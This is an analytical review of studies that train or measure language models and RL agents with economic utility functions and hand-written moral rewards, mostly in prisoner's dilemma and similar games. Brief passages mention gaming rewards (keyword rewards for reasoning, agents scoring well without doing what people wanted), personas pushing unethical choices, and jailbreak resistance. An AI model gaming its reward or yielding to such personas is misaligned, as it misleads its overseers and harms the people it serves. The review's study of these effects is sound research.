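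Wording can also affect choices without changing preferences. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found that people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma called the "Community Game" than in one called the "Stock Market Game". The difference disappeared both when the players moved in sequence and when only one of them had a choice. The name had apparently changed what players expected of each other, so an analyst who put it into the utility function would have misread the experiment. That objection doesn't apply to Capraro and Vanzo's dictators, who didn't have to predict another player's move.

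A utility function defined on words also needs a way to turn words into numbers. In *Language-Based Game Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Capraro and colleagues tried sentiment analysis, which scores how positive or negative a text is, on 61 sets of dictator-game instructions. The scores helped explain differences in giving beyond what payoffs explained. The comparison is across separate experiments, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

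### What payoffs can still do

Payoff formulas are still useful when the context stays the same. Each action then leads to one division of money, so an analyst can rewrite any norm term as a function of payoffs. In the standard version of Krupka and Weber's game, the ratings climb from −0.80 for giving nothing to 0.14 for giving $4, jump to 0.87 for an equal split, and fall to 0.18 for giving everything. This pattern is a form of inequality aversion with a bonus for exact equality. A payoff formula of that shape would fit the standard game as well as the norm term does, and would predict wrongly only when the game changed.

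A payoff formula also applies to new amounts and numbers of players, whereas Krupka and Weber's method needs new ratings for every new situation. A single formula can account for both generosity and the apparent selfishness seen when proposers compete, as Fehr and Schmidt's does.

A function that can respond to any feature of the context loses that advantage. The two versions of Krupka and Weber's game have 22 actions in total. If an analyst can choose a separate score for each action, the scores will fit any pattern of choices but won't predict anything about a third version. This is a serious objection to Levitt and List's formula, and to language-based utilities that don't limit how words affect the score. It applies much less to Krupka and Weber, who fixed all 22 ratings before looking at the choices and then estimated only two weights.

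### Outcomes, acts or descriptions

A designer has to decide whether a reward should score outcomes, acts, or acts as someone describes them. If giving someone $2 of its own $10 and taking $3 of their $5 both leave an agent with $8 and the other person with $2, a reward based on outcomes gives the agent no reason to prefer one to the other. But if that reward puts enough weight on the other person's payoff, it does give the agent a reason to find out whom its choice will hurt when the information is free.

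To score acts, the designer must list the ones that matter, such as taking someone's property or, in one of Tennant and colleagues' rewards, defecting against a player who has just cooperated. The list can protect ownership and promises, which final payoffs don't reflect, but it covers only the acts the designer thought of.

Scoring descriptions would cover far more situations, but it would also bring in people's excuses. With Krupka and Weber's weights and no noise, an agent keeps all $10 in the standard game, because keeping everything scores 5.07 and an equal split scores 4.90. In the taking version it splits the money equally, because keeping everything scores 4.89 and an equal split scores 5.01. With the weights from the Lazear data, the agent would leave the game quietly with the $10 whenever it could, because leaving scores 7.95, while staying and keeping everything scores 6.27 and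 staying and splitting equally scores 6.06.

It is not yet known whether language models use such excuses. *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, a study registered in 2026, is designed to compare their choices with full and hidden information, using 40 to 80 runs for each combination of persona and condition. A designer can run a similar check on any trained agent by presenting the same payoffs as giving, as taking, and with an option to leave unnoticed. The designer can then decide which differences in behaviour are acceptable.

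## Language models trained on an economic utility function: Lu, Dhanda, Chen and Hansen

Lu and colleagues used a social utility function to produce training data for GPT-4o, so we can compare the preferences a designer asked for with the behaviour that resulted. Before this training, they measured the model's preferences using the 18 games and the three-parameter function that van Leeuwen and Alger had used with people in Tilburg.

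### GPT-4o as an experimental participant

GPT-4o played each game 50 times. Like the Tilburg participants, it chose its own moves and guessed other players' choices. The estimates for humans assume that utility is linear in money.

| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha** | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| **Beta** | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| **Kappa** | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| **Lambda** | 7.19 | 1.77 |

If we take these numbers literally, they fit a player who strongly dislikes being ahead and barely minds being behind. GPT-4o did behave cooperatively, returning cooperation 98% of the time in the prisoner's dilemmas and trust 95% of the time in the trust games, compared with 31% and 33% for people.

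But GPT-4o barely responded to changes in the payoffs. Among people, 15% returned cooperation when doing so meant giving up 45 points, and 50% did when it meant giving up 5. GPT-4o's rate stayed between 90% and 100% in all six dilemmas. Its predictions about other players also had little relation to its own choices. It predicted that 33% of players would cooperate after a defection, but it cooperated only 2% of the time in that situation.

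This lack of variation makes beta hard to interpret. Ignoring kappa, a second mover should return cooperation or trust if beta is larger than the points they would give up divided by the lead over the other player that they would avoid. Across the 12 dilemmas and trust games, this threshold ranges from 0.08 to 0.56. A beta of 0.61 is above every threshold, but so is 0.8, and a player who always reciprocated without looking at the payoffs would behave the same way. The exact estimate depends on the few occasions when GPT-4o did not reciprocate, about four fifths of which came from the three games with the highest thresholds.

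The low lambda is misleading for the same reason. It usually indicates a player who follows the payoffs closely, but a player with a fixed habit is just as predictable. Lu and colleagues therefore call their estimates "pseudo-true values", meaning the numbers that best reproduce GPT-4o's behaviour assuming the formula holds. The researchers do not claim to have recovered its actual preferences.

The estimates also depend on the wording of the game. Those in the table come from a machine-optimised version of the instructions. With van Leeuwen and Alger's original instructions, GPT-4o cooperated after a defection 95% of the time instead of 2%. If we again ignore kappa, the formula fits such generosity towards defectors only with a negative alpha.

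Chen, Hansen and Lu later described the project in a policy paper, *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*. For GPT-4o, they report a beta of 0.67, an alpha of 0.18 and a kappa indistinguishable from zero. Beta is high in both accounts, but one alpha is five times the other. The policy paper cites the 2025 version of the study, which may explain the difference.

### From a formula to 400 examples

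Before training anything, Lu and colleagues tried describing the preferences in the prompt. When they told GPT-4o to be purely self-interested, it still chose to cooperate every time and to trust 97% of the time. When they told it to balance self-interest against Kantian morality, it cooperated in almost every case, whatever the payoffs. These prompts contained no formula, weights or procedure, so more detailed instructions might produce better results. Lu and colleagues accept that such instructions might work, but regard them as hard-coding decisions.

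They then trained two copies of the model, one to be selfish and one to be Kantian. The selfish agent's utility was its own expected payoff, with alpha, beta and kappa all set to zero. The Kantian agent had a kappa of 0.5, which weights the selfish and Kantian payoffs equally, and its alpha and beta were again zero. The calculations for both agents used the Tilburg participants' average guesses about one another, which were that 33% would cooperate when moving first, 28% would cooperate in response to cooperation and 11% would cooperate after a defection.

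In one training example, two cooperators get 81 points each and two defectors get 38 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator 34. A selfish second mover defects in either case, because 90 beats 81 and 38 beats 34. A selfish first mover compares

0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16

from cooperating with

0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72

from defecting, and so cooperates. The answer in the example is to open with cooperation but never reply with it.

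The Kantian agent should play the same game differently, by cooperating first, returning cooperation and defecting after a defection. A player who returns cooperation gives up 9 points, but only in the 33% of cases where the other player cooperates first, so the average loss is about 3 points. If both players returned cooperation, their combined payoff would rise from 124 to 162.

Each agent trained on 400 examples, each containing instructions, a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a worked answer with the arithmetic written out. The payoffs varied across examples. For 80% of the examples, Lu and colleagues kept only games where the agent's best plan differed from that of other types, such as altruists. They picked the remaining 20% at random.

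This method trained GPT-4o to imitate computed answers. Unlike Tennant and colleagues' rewards, it never scored the model's own moves. It also requires calculating the best answer in advance, which is easy in a game with three decisions but impossible for most of the work people give language models.

### What the agents learned

| | People | GPT-4o | Told to be selfish | Trained to be selfish | Told to be Kantian | Trained to be Kantian |
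|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opens with cooperation** | 30% | 97% | 66% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| **Returns cooperation** | 31% | 98% | 100% | 0% | 99% | 89% |
| **Cooperates after defection** | 6% | 2% | 34% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| **Returns trust** | 33% | 95% | 97% | 55% | 99% | 88% |
| **Offers an equal split** | 51% | 96% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Accepts an unequal offer** | 91% | 92% | 95% | 56% | 52% | 49% |

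In the kind of game both agents had trained on, the selfish agent never returned cooperation, while the Kantian agent usually did.

The Kantian agent also responded somewhat to payoffs. In one dilemma, two cooperators together get 90 points, but a defector and a cooperator together get 100, so even a Kantian should not return cooperation. The agent returned it only 32% of the time. In another, two cooperators together get 110 points, compared with 100 if one defects. Returning cooperation loses the agent 35 points in 33% of cases, or 11.6 on average, which slightly outweighs the Kantian gain of 10. The agent still returned cooperation every time.

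The selfish agent opened by cooperating in all six dilemmas, although under the beliefs used in training it should have done so in only one. Lu and colleagues suggest that its training data included too many examples in which cooperating first was the best move.

The other two kinds of game are a better test of whether the agents had learned the formulas, because the training examples included neither. A selfish player never returns trust, but the selfish agent returned it 55% of the time.

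In the ultimatum games, rejecting an offer leaves both players with 10 points, and even the worst offer gives the responder 15. Both formulas therefore favour accepting every offer. The selfish agent accepted none of the 15-point offers and 14% of the 20-point ones, and the Kantian agent accepted 2% of the 15-point offers. Before training, GPT-4o accepted 54% of the 15-point offers and at least 96% of the others. In these games, training moved both agents further from the formulas that generated their examples.

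Lu and colleagues also tested versions of the agents without identity cues. Without the cues, the selfish agent returned trust 9% of the time instead of 55%, and the Kantian agent accepted 86% of unequal offers instead of 49%. Both changes brought the agents closer to the behavior their utility functions predict, though the paper describes the effect of the cues as limited.

Fitting the function to the trained agents' choices in all 18 games gives another comparison between target and result.

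| | Selfish: target | Selfish: estimate | Kantian: target | Kantian: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alpha** | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 |
| **Beta** | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 |
| **Kappa** | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

The Kantian agent's kappa was close to its target, but the agent kept most of GPT-4o's original beta. The selfish agent ended up with almost the same beta as the people in Tilburg and a larger kappa.

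Lu and colleagues point out that the data provide little information about kappa when an agent expects others to behave as it does. The Kantian agent nearly had this expectation. It expected 85% of players to open with cooperation and 80% to cooperate in return, far more than its training examples had assumed. With those expectations, even a selfish player would open with cooperation, so the agent's opening moves are weak evidence of whether it had learned the Kantian motive.

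### Cars and prices

Lu and colleagues then tested the agents on dilemmas about self-driving cars from a study by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues. In the first, a car must kill either its passenger or ten pedestrians. GPT-4o and both trained agents judged it moral to sacrifice the passenger in every run, so this question could not distinguish between them. Among people, 74% to 79% made the same judgment.

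In the second, the respondent is in the car with a coworker or a family member, and there are 20 pedestrians. The table shows how willing respondents were, on a scale from 0 to 100, to buy a car that saves the most lives. Lu and colleagues read the human figures off a graph.

| | With a family member | With a coworker |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 27 | 36.5 |
| **GPT-4o** | 66 | 71 |
| **Selfish agent** | 20 | 87.5 |
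| **Kantian agent** | 66 | 67 |

The selfish agent's willingness to buy a car that protects its passengers was 0 when riding with a family member and about 1 when riding with a coworker. Lu and colleagues interpret this difference as self-interest responding to higher personal stakes. But the agent is a passenger in both cases, so a selfish buyer would want the protective car in both.

The answers that average 20 were also erratic. Their standard deviation is 40.1, the same as 40 answers of 100 and 160 answers of 0 would produce. The Kantian agent was more consistent, but its answers were so close to those of untrained GPT-4o that the training may have contributed little to its consistency.

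In the last application, two copies of an agent set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Competing sellers who each maximise their own profit in a single round would charge 1.47, and a monopolist who owns both products would charge 1.93. One prompt emphasised long-run profit, and the other encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs.

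| Prompt | GPT-4o | Selfish agents | Kantian agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Long-run profit** | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| **Undercutting** | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

The Kantian agents charged the least under both prompts. Lu and colleagues consider prices below the competitive level consistent with a preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt, but the formula implies higher prices, because it includes the sellers' profits and not the buyers' payoffs. A seller who considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price therefore has a reason to raise its own. With a kappa of 0.5, two such sellers would charge about 1.71 in a single round, and with a kappa of 1 they would charge the monopoly price. The low prices must come from something else, such as the model's existing associations with words like "moral". A designer who wants a Kantian term to protect buyers has to include their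 payoffs in it.

The pricing results are also based on very few runs, and the two accounts of them differ. Chen and colleagues report that the selfish agents settled at the monopoly price and that GPT-4o sometimes exceeded it. In the 2026 version of the study, the selfish agents stayed well below that price and GPT-4o did not exceed it.

Some effects of the training had no obvious connection to the formula. Chen and colleagues report that Kantian training raised GPT-4o's score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 0.22 to 0.84, although none of the 400 dilemmas concerned harmful requests. The improvement might come from Kantian reasoning or from practice at working through a problem step by step. Comparing the Kantian agent's score with the selfish agent's would help separate these explanations.

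### Measured preferences in other models

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with much more capable models, but Lu and colleagues also tested two of the company's 2025 reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini. Without any special training, both followed the selfish formula more closely than the agent trained on it. They opened with cooperation in at most 2% of dilemmas, almost never returned trust and accepted every unequal offer.

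Models also differ in whether they adjust to the rules of a game. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026), only five of ten leading models offered more when the other player could reject the offer than when the other player could not.

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) estimated Fehr-Schmidt parameters for models that anyone can download. In eight of the nine models with estimates, beta, the weight on being ahead, was between about 1.5 and 3.7. (They call this weight alpha and report its logarithm.) They compare it with a human average of about 0.42, while the average in the later version of Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis is 0.33. Fehr and Schmidt had ruled out values of 1 or more for people. But the estimates come from dictator games, where any beta above 0.5 makes an equal split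 the best choice, so their exact size depends on how the models' offers were scattered around that split.

The more important result for a designer is that Mistral Small 3.1's offers depended heavily on its role. It recommended giving away about 1% when Cook and colleagues asked it to advise a dictator, gave about 16% when they addressed it directly as the dictator, and gave about 44% when they described the game in the third person and asked it to play the dictator. The size of the pot made practically no difference. Gemma 3 gave nothing in any role. Weights estimated from a model that plays for itself may therefore be wrong for the same model when it advises a user.

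### From simple choices to games

Even with the role held constant, preferences measured in simple choices may not predict behaviour in a game. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) tests this with Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. It compares each model's choices in 15 preference tests, including Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk's, with its behaviour in three games about public goods, collective risks and shared resources.

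Their utility function has weights for money, inequality and the environment, and another parameter divides the weight on money between the model and its partner. They estimated all of these jointly with parameters for decision errors, such as failing to plan ahead, repeating the previous move or choosing at random. Without the error parameters, an analyst could mistake a model that overlooks future benefits for a selfish one.

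All three models valued their partner's money about as much as their own in the preference tests, but gave it almost no weight in the games. Poor planning cannot fully explain the gap, because it persisted in the final round, when no later rounds remained to plan for. A designer who relied on the preference tests would have expected much more generous agents.

Abels and colleagues gave the models 23 different sets of priorities to follow, then used the parameters fitted in one game to predict choices in the others. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as predictions that assumed the models followed their assigned priorities perfectly.

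The result is encouraging, but the transfer test was fairly easy in two respects. The models knew in advance what rule their computer-controlled partner would follow, and each game was described in only one way. The test therefore covered new incentives but not new wording, even though changes in wording had strongly affected GPT-4o and Mistral Small.

Instructions alone were less reliable. When Abels and colleagues told the models to care only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight averaged 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

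### From choices to effort

A model's choices between outcomes may also be weak evidence of how hard it will work for them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals. The models' choices were highly consistent, and a utility ranking fitted to some of these choices predicted 94% of the rest.

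The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. They were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other language models judged pairs of entries without being told which outcomes were involved. If a model's preferences motivated it, its entries should have been better when it was competing for an outcome it ranked highly.

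Entries written for a highly ranked outcome were not noticeably better than those written for a low-ranked one, beating them 51.2% of the time, with a 95% range of 48.7% to 53.6%. The judges could detect differences in quality, because entries written after a direct appeal for effort beat ordinary ones 76.8% of the time. Consequences did have some effect. When winning would fund something harmful, entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries whose prompts named no outcome. Zhou and Ackerman had picked harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

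These rankings cover lives saved and public policies rather than divisions of money. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and no one had trained the models they tested to pursue the outcomes they ranked highly. Even so, the result is a warning about agents like those of Lu and colleagues, who measured their agents' preferences almost entirely through choices between listed options. A designer who wants an agent to negotiate fairly should test it in negotiations, where it has to find the fair proposal itself and argue for it.

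## Moral rewards written by hand: the prisoner's dilemma experiments of Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi

Lu and colleagues worked out the best answers in advance, but a designer who trains by reward doesn't have to. Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi of University College London have written moral rewards for two kinds of agent, first a small table of numbers and then a language model.

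### Simple agents first

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that know only what both players did in the last round. The agents use Q-learning. For each of the four possible combinations of moves in that round, an agent estimates the reward each next move will bring, now and later, and updates the estimates during play. Each pair of agents played 10,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers repeated each pairing 100 times. Players got 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 2 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 4 and their partner got 1.

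A selfish agent's reward was its own points. The other agents had moral rewards:

| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | Own points + other player's points |
| **Deontological** | −5 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the last round, otherwise 0 |
| **Equality** | 1 − (gap between the two players' points / their total) |
| **Kindness** | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
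| **Mixed** | Half equality, half kindness (rescaled so that cooperating earns 1) |

Utilitarianism judges an act by the total good it produces, and deontological ethics judges it by whether it follows a rule.

The selfish agent learned to defect every time. The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents always cooperated with one another, and the selfish agent exploited all four in every run. More training would not teach the utilitarian agent to defend itself. An exploiter and its victim together earn 5 points and two defectors earn 4, so the utilitarian agent gets more reward when it is exploited than when it retaliates.

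The deontological agent has no such reason to cooperate with a defector. Its reward is zero whatever it does to a player who has just defected, and its estimates start at zero, so the two moves stay tied. The most likely cause of its continued cooperation is the way the program breaks ties.

The equality agent defected against the selfish one and so avoided exploitation. But two equality agents ended up defecting against each other in half the runs, since 2 points each is as equal as 3 points each. Fehr and Schmidt's formula would give 3 points each a higher value, because it includes the player's own payoff. The equality agent also exploited cooperative partners in 15% to 20% of runs, although doing so lowers its reward. Tennant and colleagues traced this exploitation to slow learning, and it faded with longer training.

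### The same idea with a language model

In experiments published in 2025, Tennant and colleagues used Gemma2-2b-it, an open model with about two billion parameters. They chose a small model because many agents will probably run on people's own devices. The payoffs match the prisoner's dilemma in the first section. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

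The prompt shows the payoff table and both players' last moves. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi call the moves "action1" and "action2" and leave out cooperation, defection and the name of the game, so that the model cannot simply repeat what it has read about prisoner's dilemmas. The model has to reply with one of the two action names and no reasoning. They also ask the model which action would earn the highest possible score, even when training rewards something else, so moral training in this setup teaches the model to act against a literal reading of its instructions.

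In the main experiments, the opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the model's move from the previous round. The model made five moves in each of 1,000 episodes, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm updated it after each episode. The researchers trained five copies of the model on each reward.

Write M for the model's points in a round and O for the opponent's. Let P be 3 if the model defects against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. The four rewards are then:

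| Reward | Formula | Closest match among the economists' formulas |
|---|---|---|
| **Game** | M | Self-interest |
| **Utilitarian** | M + O | Equal weight on both payoffs |
| **Deontological** | −P | A norm term with no payoffs |
| **Game + deontological** | M − P | Self-interest plus a norm term |

If the model produces anything other than one of the two action names, it gets −6 instead.

The utilitarian reward gives the opponent's points the same weight whether the model is behind or ahead, whereas Charness and Rabin's average participant gave almost no weight to the payoff of someone who had more. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, the reward has an alpha of −0.5, which their restrictions rule out.

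The penalty P resembles reciprocity because it depends on what the opponent has done. But the economists' reciprocity terms change the weight on the other person's payoff, so they matter more when more money is at stake, while P is the same whether the opponent loses 3 points or 300 from a defection. P is also only half of reciprocity, since it protects players who cooperate but gives the model no reason to punish those who defect. P has the practical advantage that the designer needs to know only the opponent's last move, whereas the utilitarian reward requires the opponent's points.

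### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the opponent cooperated in the last round and the model has the combined reward, M − P. If the opponent cooperates again, the model scores 3 by cooperating and 4 − P by defecting. If the opponent defects, the scores are 0 and 1 − P. Defecting earns one extra point in either case, so any penalty above 1 makes cooperation the better move in a single round. With a penalty of 3, defecting scores 1 or −2, compared with 3 or 0 for cooperating. Under the deontological reward alone, any penalty above zero is enough.

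The threshold depends on the scale of the points. If a designer multiplied all the payoffs by 25, the temptation to defect would grow to 25 points, and a penalty of 3 would no longer deter defection. Tennant and colleagues tried payoffs of up to 100 points but kept the 0-to-4 scale, which was part of the combination of settings that trained most stably.

### What the model learned

With the game reward, the model learned to defect. Defecting scores more in a single round, but over many rounds against tit-for-tat, a steady defector earns 1 point per round where a steady cooperator would have earned 3. The training seems to have taught the model to maximise each round's reward separately.

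The deontological model almost never defected against an opponent who had just cooperated. During training it also began to cooperate more generally, although its reward did not encourage this. The utilitarian model settled into mutual cooperation.

The model with the combined reward cooperated about half the time while avoiding defection against cooperators. Under the reward formula, the better single move is to copy the opponent's last move, so the model should play tit-for-tat itself. This explains the cooperation rate, because two tit-for-tat players starting from random positions cooperate half the time on average.

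When the opponent was another model learning at the same time, the results for the game and deontological rewards were similar. The utilitarian and combined rewards produced slightly more defection.

It is hard to tell how much of this behaviour was new, because the untrained model mostly failed to answer with a valid action name. Adding a description of utilitarian or deontological ethics to its prompt didn't fix that, so the experiment provides no comparison between moral training and moral instructions. The researchers excluded about one in six early runs because the model never produced a valid answer during training.

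They also tested whether moral training could undo selfish training. They trained models on the game reward for 500 episodes, then on the deontological or utilitarian reward for another 500. Cooperation rose but did not reach the level of models trained on a moral reward throughout. The comparison is slightly unfair because the retrained models had only half as many moral episodes. In later tests, the two groups played similarly.

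### The game that told the two goals apart

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models, without further training, on the prisoner's dilemma and four other games. They renamed the actions "action3" and "action4" and used an opponent that moved at random. The table shows the two players' combined points in each game. The last two columns give the average combined points when one player always makes the same move and the opponent is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

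| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Average: always cooperate | Average: always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| **Chicken** | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| **Bach or Stravinsky** | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **Defective Coordination** | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time in all five games. Against a random opponent, cooperating is the best way to raise the players' combined score in the first three games and as good as any other strategy in the fourth. In the fifth, Defective Coordination, two defectors get 4 points each and two cooperators get 1 each, so constant cooperation produces only a quarter of the total that constant defection would. The model therefore failed in the only game that could distinguish a player who maximises the total from one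 who simply cooperates.

The training game could not separate the two rules either. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating adds 2 points to the total whatever the opponent does, so a model that always cooperates receives exactly the same rewards as one that chooses the action with the larger total. Experimenters face the same problem when a single gift could come from several motives. Here the designer knew the exact reward formula but could not know which rule the model would learn from it.

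Tennant and colleagues suggest that training on the prisoner's dilemma biased the model towards cooperation, and that the model may be unable to take the opponent's previous move into account. The second explanation cannot explain the failure in Defective Coordination, because a random opponent's last move does not predict its next one, and the payoff table alone is enough to show that defecting is better. Perhaps a model of this size, answering without reasoning, could not do the addition.

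Other tests suggest that the models had learned something even simpler than "cooperate". They may have learned to pick an action partly by its number or its place in the payoff table, which always matched its moral meaning during training. When the researchers kept the original action names but swapped their meanings, the selfish model looked moral and the moral models looked worse, because each kept choosing the name it had learned to choose. With the new names, reversing only the rows or only the columns of the table made little difference, but reversing both made the selfish model more cooperative than the utilitarian and deontological ones.

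### Did the rule transfer better?

In a conference talk on the paper, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) concluded that norm-based policies generalise better than utilitarian ones. The deontological model did keep to its rule in all five games, cooperating after cooperation and mostly defecting after defection. But keeping to the rule was an easier test than maximising total payoff, because a player who always cooperates never breaks the rule. Judged by the rule, the utilitarian model did just as well as the deontological one.

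Obeying the rule also sometimes benefits no one. In Defective Coordination, two players who always obey it and start by cooperating will stay at 1 point each forever, because the rule forbids either of them to make the move that could earn them both 4. That move is harmless and counts as a defection only because the researchers labelled it one. Salonia found much the same problem with the Kantian term.

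The combined reward has a different problem in this game. A player who expects the opponent to defect gains 4 points by defecting too, so the penalty of 3 is too small to enforce the rule, even though it was three times as large as needed in training.

The learned behaviour also weakened as the prompts became less like the training prompt. The models played much as before when the researchers described the same payoffs in sentences instead of a table. When the prompt gave no payoffs and asked whether to clean a shared flat or wait for the flatmate to do it, the models' choices moved closer to random. The moral models still leaned towards cooperation, and the selfish model towards defection.

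Realistic settings can greatly change how language models behave, even without moral training. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) placed nine models in prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games about honest reporting, privacy and pollution. Every model cooperated more than in a neutral version of the games, but the average rate of moral choices ranged from 7.9% for Qwen-3-235B-A22B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini.

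One of these games also shows what a reward for total points can miss. Two companies decide whether to train their models on data that violates users' privacy. If both respect privacy, they split the market evenly, and if only one does, the other takes 75% of it. The companies' combined profit is the same in both cases, so the utilitarian reward would be the same too. The payoffs do not count the effects on the people whose privacy is at stake.

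Tennant and colleagues propose training on more varied prompts and games. *Moral Intrinsic Rewards for Automated Alignment of LLM Agents*, a workshop abstract on the same experiments, also names training across many diverse environments as the next step. Variety will help only if the new games separate the goals the designer wants to distinguish. Adding Stag Hunt would make little difference, because cooperating raises the players' combined payoff there too, whatever the opponent does. Training on Defective Coordination would penalise a model that cooperates without looking at the payoffs, and shuffling the action names and table positions would penalise one that chooses actions by their labels.

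### Rewarding moral reasoning

Tennant and colleagues score only the move, while An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, also score the text in which a model explains its decision. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about four billion parameters, on written dilemmas with two options each. In one, the choice is whether to kill a wounded enemy soldier who cannot fight now but soon will be able to.

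Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, supplied the correct answers by reasoning through each dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a believer in virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. It decided that the utilitarian would kill the soldier and the other two would not. An and Du then trained a separate copy of Qwen for each theory, with this reward:

- 3 points for the option that the theory favours, −1 for the other option and −3 if the decision is unclear
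- 0.3 points for each of the theory's keywords that appears in the reasoning, up to a maximum of 2

A wrong decision with every keyword scores 1 and a right decision with none scores 3, so the model cannot make up for a wrong decision by using keywords. But the second part rewards words rather than arguments, so a model that makes the right decision can raise its reward from 3 to 5 by mentioning enough keywords, whether or not they relate to how it decided.

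An and Du kept only the 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, using 119 for training and 50 for testing. This avoids much of the difficulty with the prisoner's dilemma, because a model that follows a general idea of decent behaviour cannot satisfy all three theories at once.

| | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before reward training** | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
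| **Trained as a utilitarian** | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| **Trained as a deontologist** | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Virtue training did not raise the virtue score above its starting level. An and Du think this is because the model already favoured virtue ethics.

The scores compare the three theories with one another and always add up to 1, so 0.964 does not mean that the model chose the utilitarian option 96% of the time. The table also shows each model at its best point during training, as measured on the test dilemmas, which inflates the results. This matters little for the utilitarian model, which was still at its best when training ended, but the deontological model peaked halfway through and then got worse. The utilitarian result is good evidence that a written reward can carry over to new dilemmas of the same kind, at least when another model's output is the standard for what counts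 as utilitarian. It doesn't show that the keywords helped, because the results do not separate the effect of the keywords from the effect of the decision reward.

### Moral training under pressure

An agent trained to behave well may later be told to play a character who does not. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, tested whether moral rewards protect against this. The study's largest model, Gemma-2-27B, has more than ten times as many parameters as the model Tennant and colleagues used. It played the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, and its reward was its game points plus one of two moral rewards. One scored its actions, as Tennant and colleagues did, and the other was a score from 0 to 4 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave to its moral reasoning.

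A quarter of the training episodes included a persona that encouraged unethical choices. Singh then gave the models 205 written scenarios on topics such as corruption and whistleblowing, with and without personas, and scored their choices on measures including harm, deception and selfishness, where lower scores are better.

| Training | Score without a persona | Average increase with a persona |
|---|---|---|
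| **None** | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| **Random reward** | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| **Game points + reward for actions** | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| **Game points + reward for reasoning** | 0.045 | 0.030 |

Training with the random reward used the same personas, so exposure to them alone does not explain the improvement. But the protection was incomplete. When the persona was a well-known fictional character, even the model trained on reasoning scored an average of 0.167, compared with 0.280 for the untrained model.

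The training also lowered accuracy on a benchmark of yes-or-no moral questions, from 78% to 67% or 68%, a drop that the persona tests alone would not have shown.

The result for the action reward is puzzling. The 27-billion-parameter model already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training, so the reward had little to correct, and its moral part applied in only 10 of 3,040 moves. Yet game points alone do not seem to explain the improvement. In a smaller test with 30 scenarios and no personas during training, a model trained only on game points worsened by 0.153 under pressure, almost as much as the untrained model, which worsened by 0.162. With the action reward added, the model worsened by 0.032.

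Singh suggests that a few rare rewards may be enough to push training in a moral direction, but acknowledges that any rare reward, moral or not, might have the same effect. The comparison with the random reward doesn't resolve this, because the random reward was given after every move. It is a closer match for the reasoning reward, since both were given every time and covered the same range. But no one has checked Claude's scores against human moral judgments, and the model may have learned Claude's standards in particular.

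Rewarding reasoning was also not always better than rewarding actions. In the smaller test, the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model worsened by 0.061 with the reasoning reward and 0.046 with the action reward, although the margins of error overlapped.

### Combining written and learned rewards

*Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) places alignment methods on a scale from fixed rules to values learned entirely from data. Fixed rules are easy to inspect, but they can contradict one another and rarely cover every situation. Learned values adapt better, but an agent may find ways to score well without doing what people wanted. Rewards written by hand fall in between, because the designer states the principle and the agent learns how to act on it.

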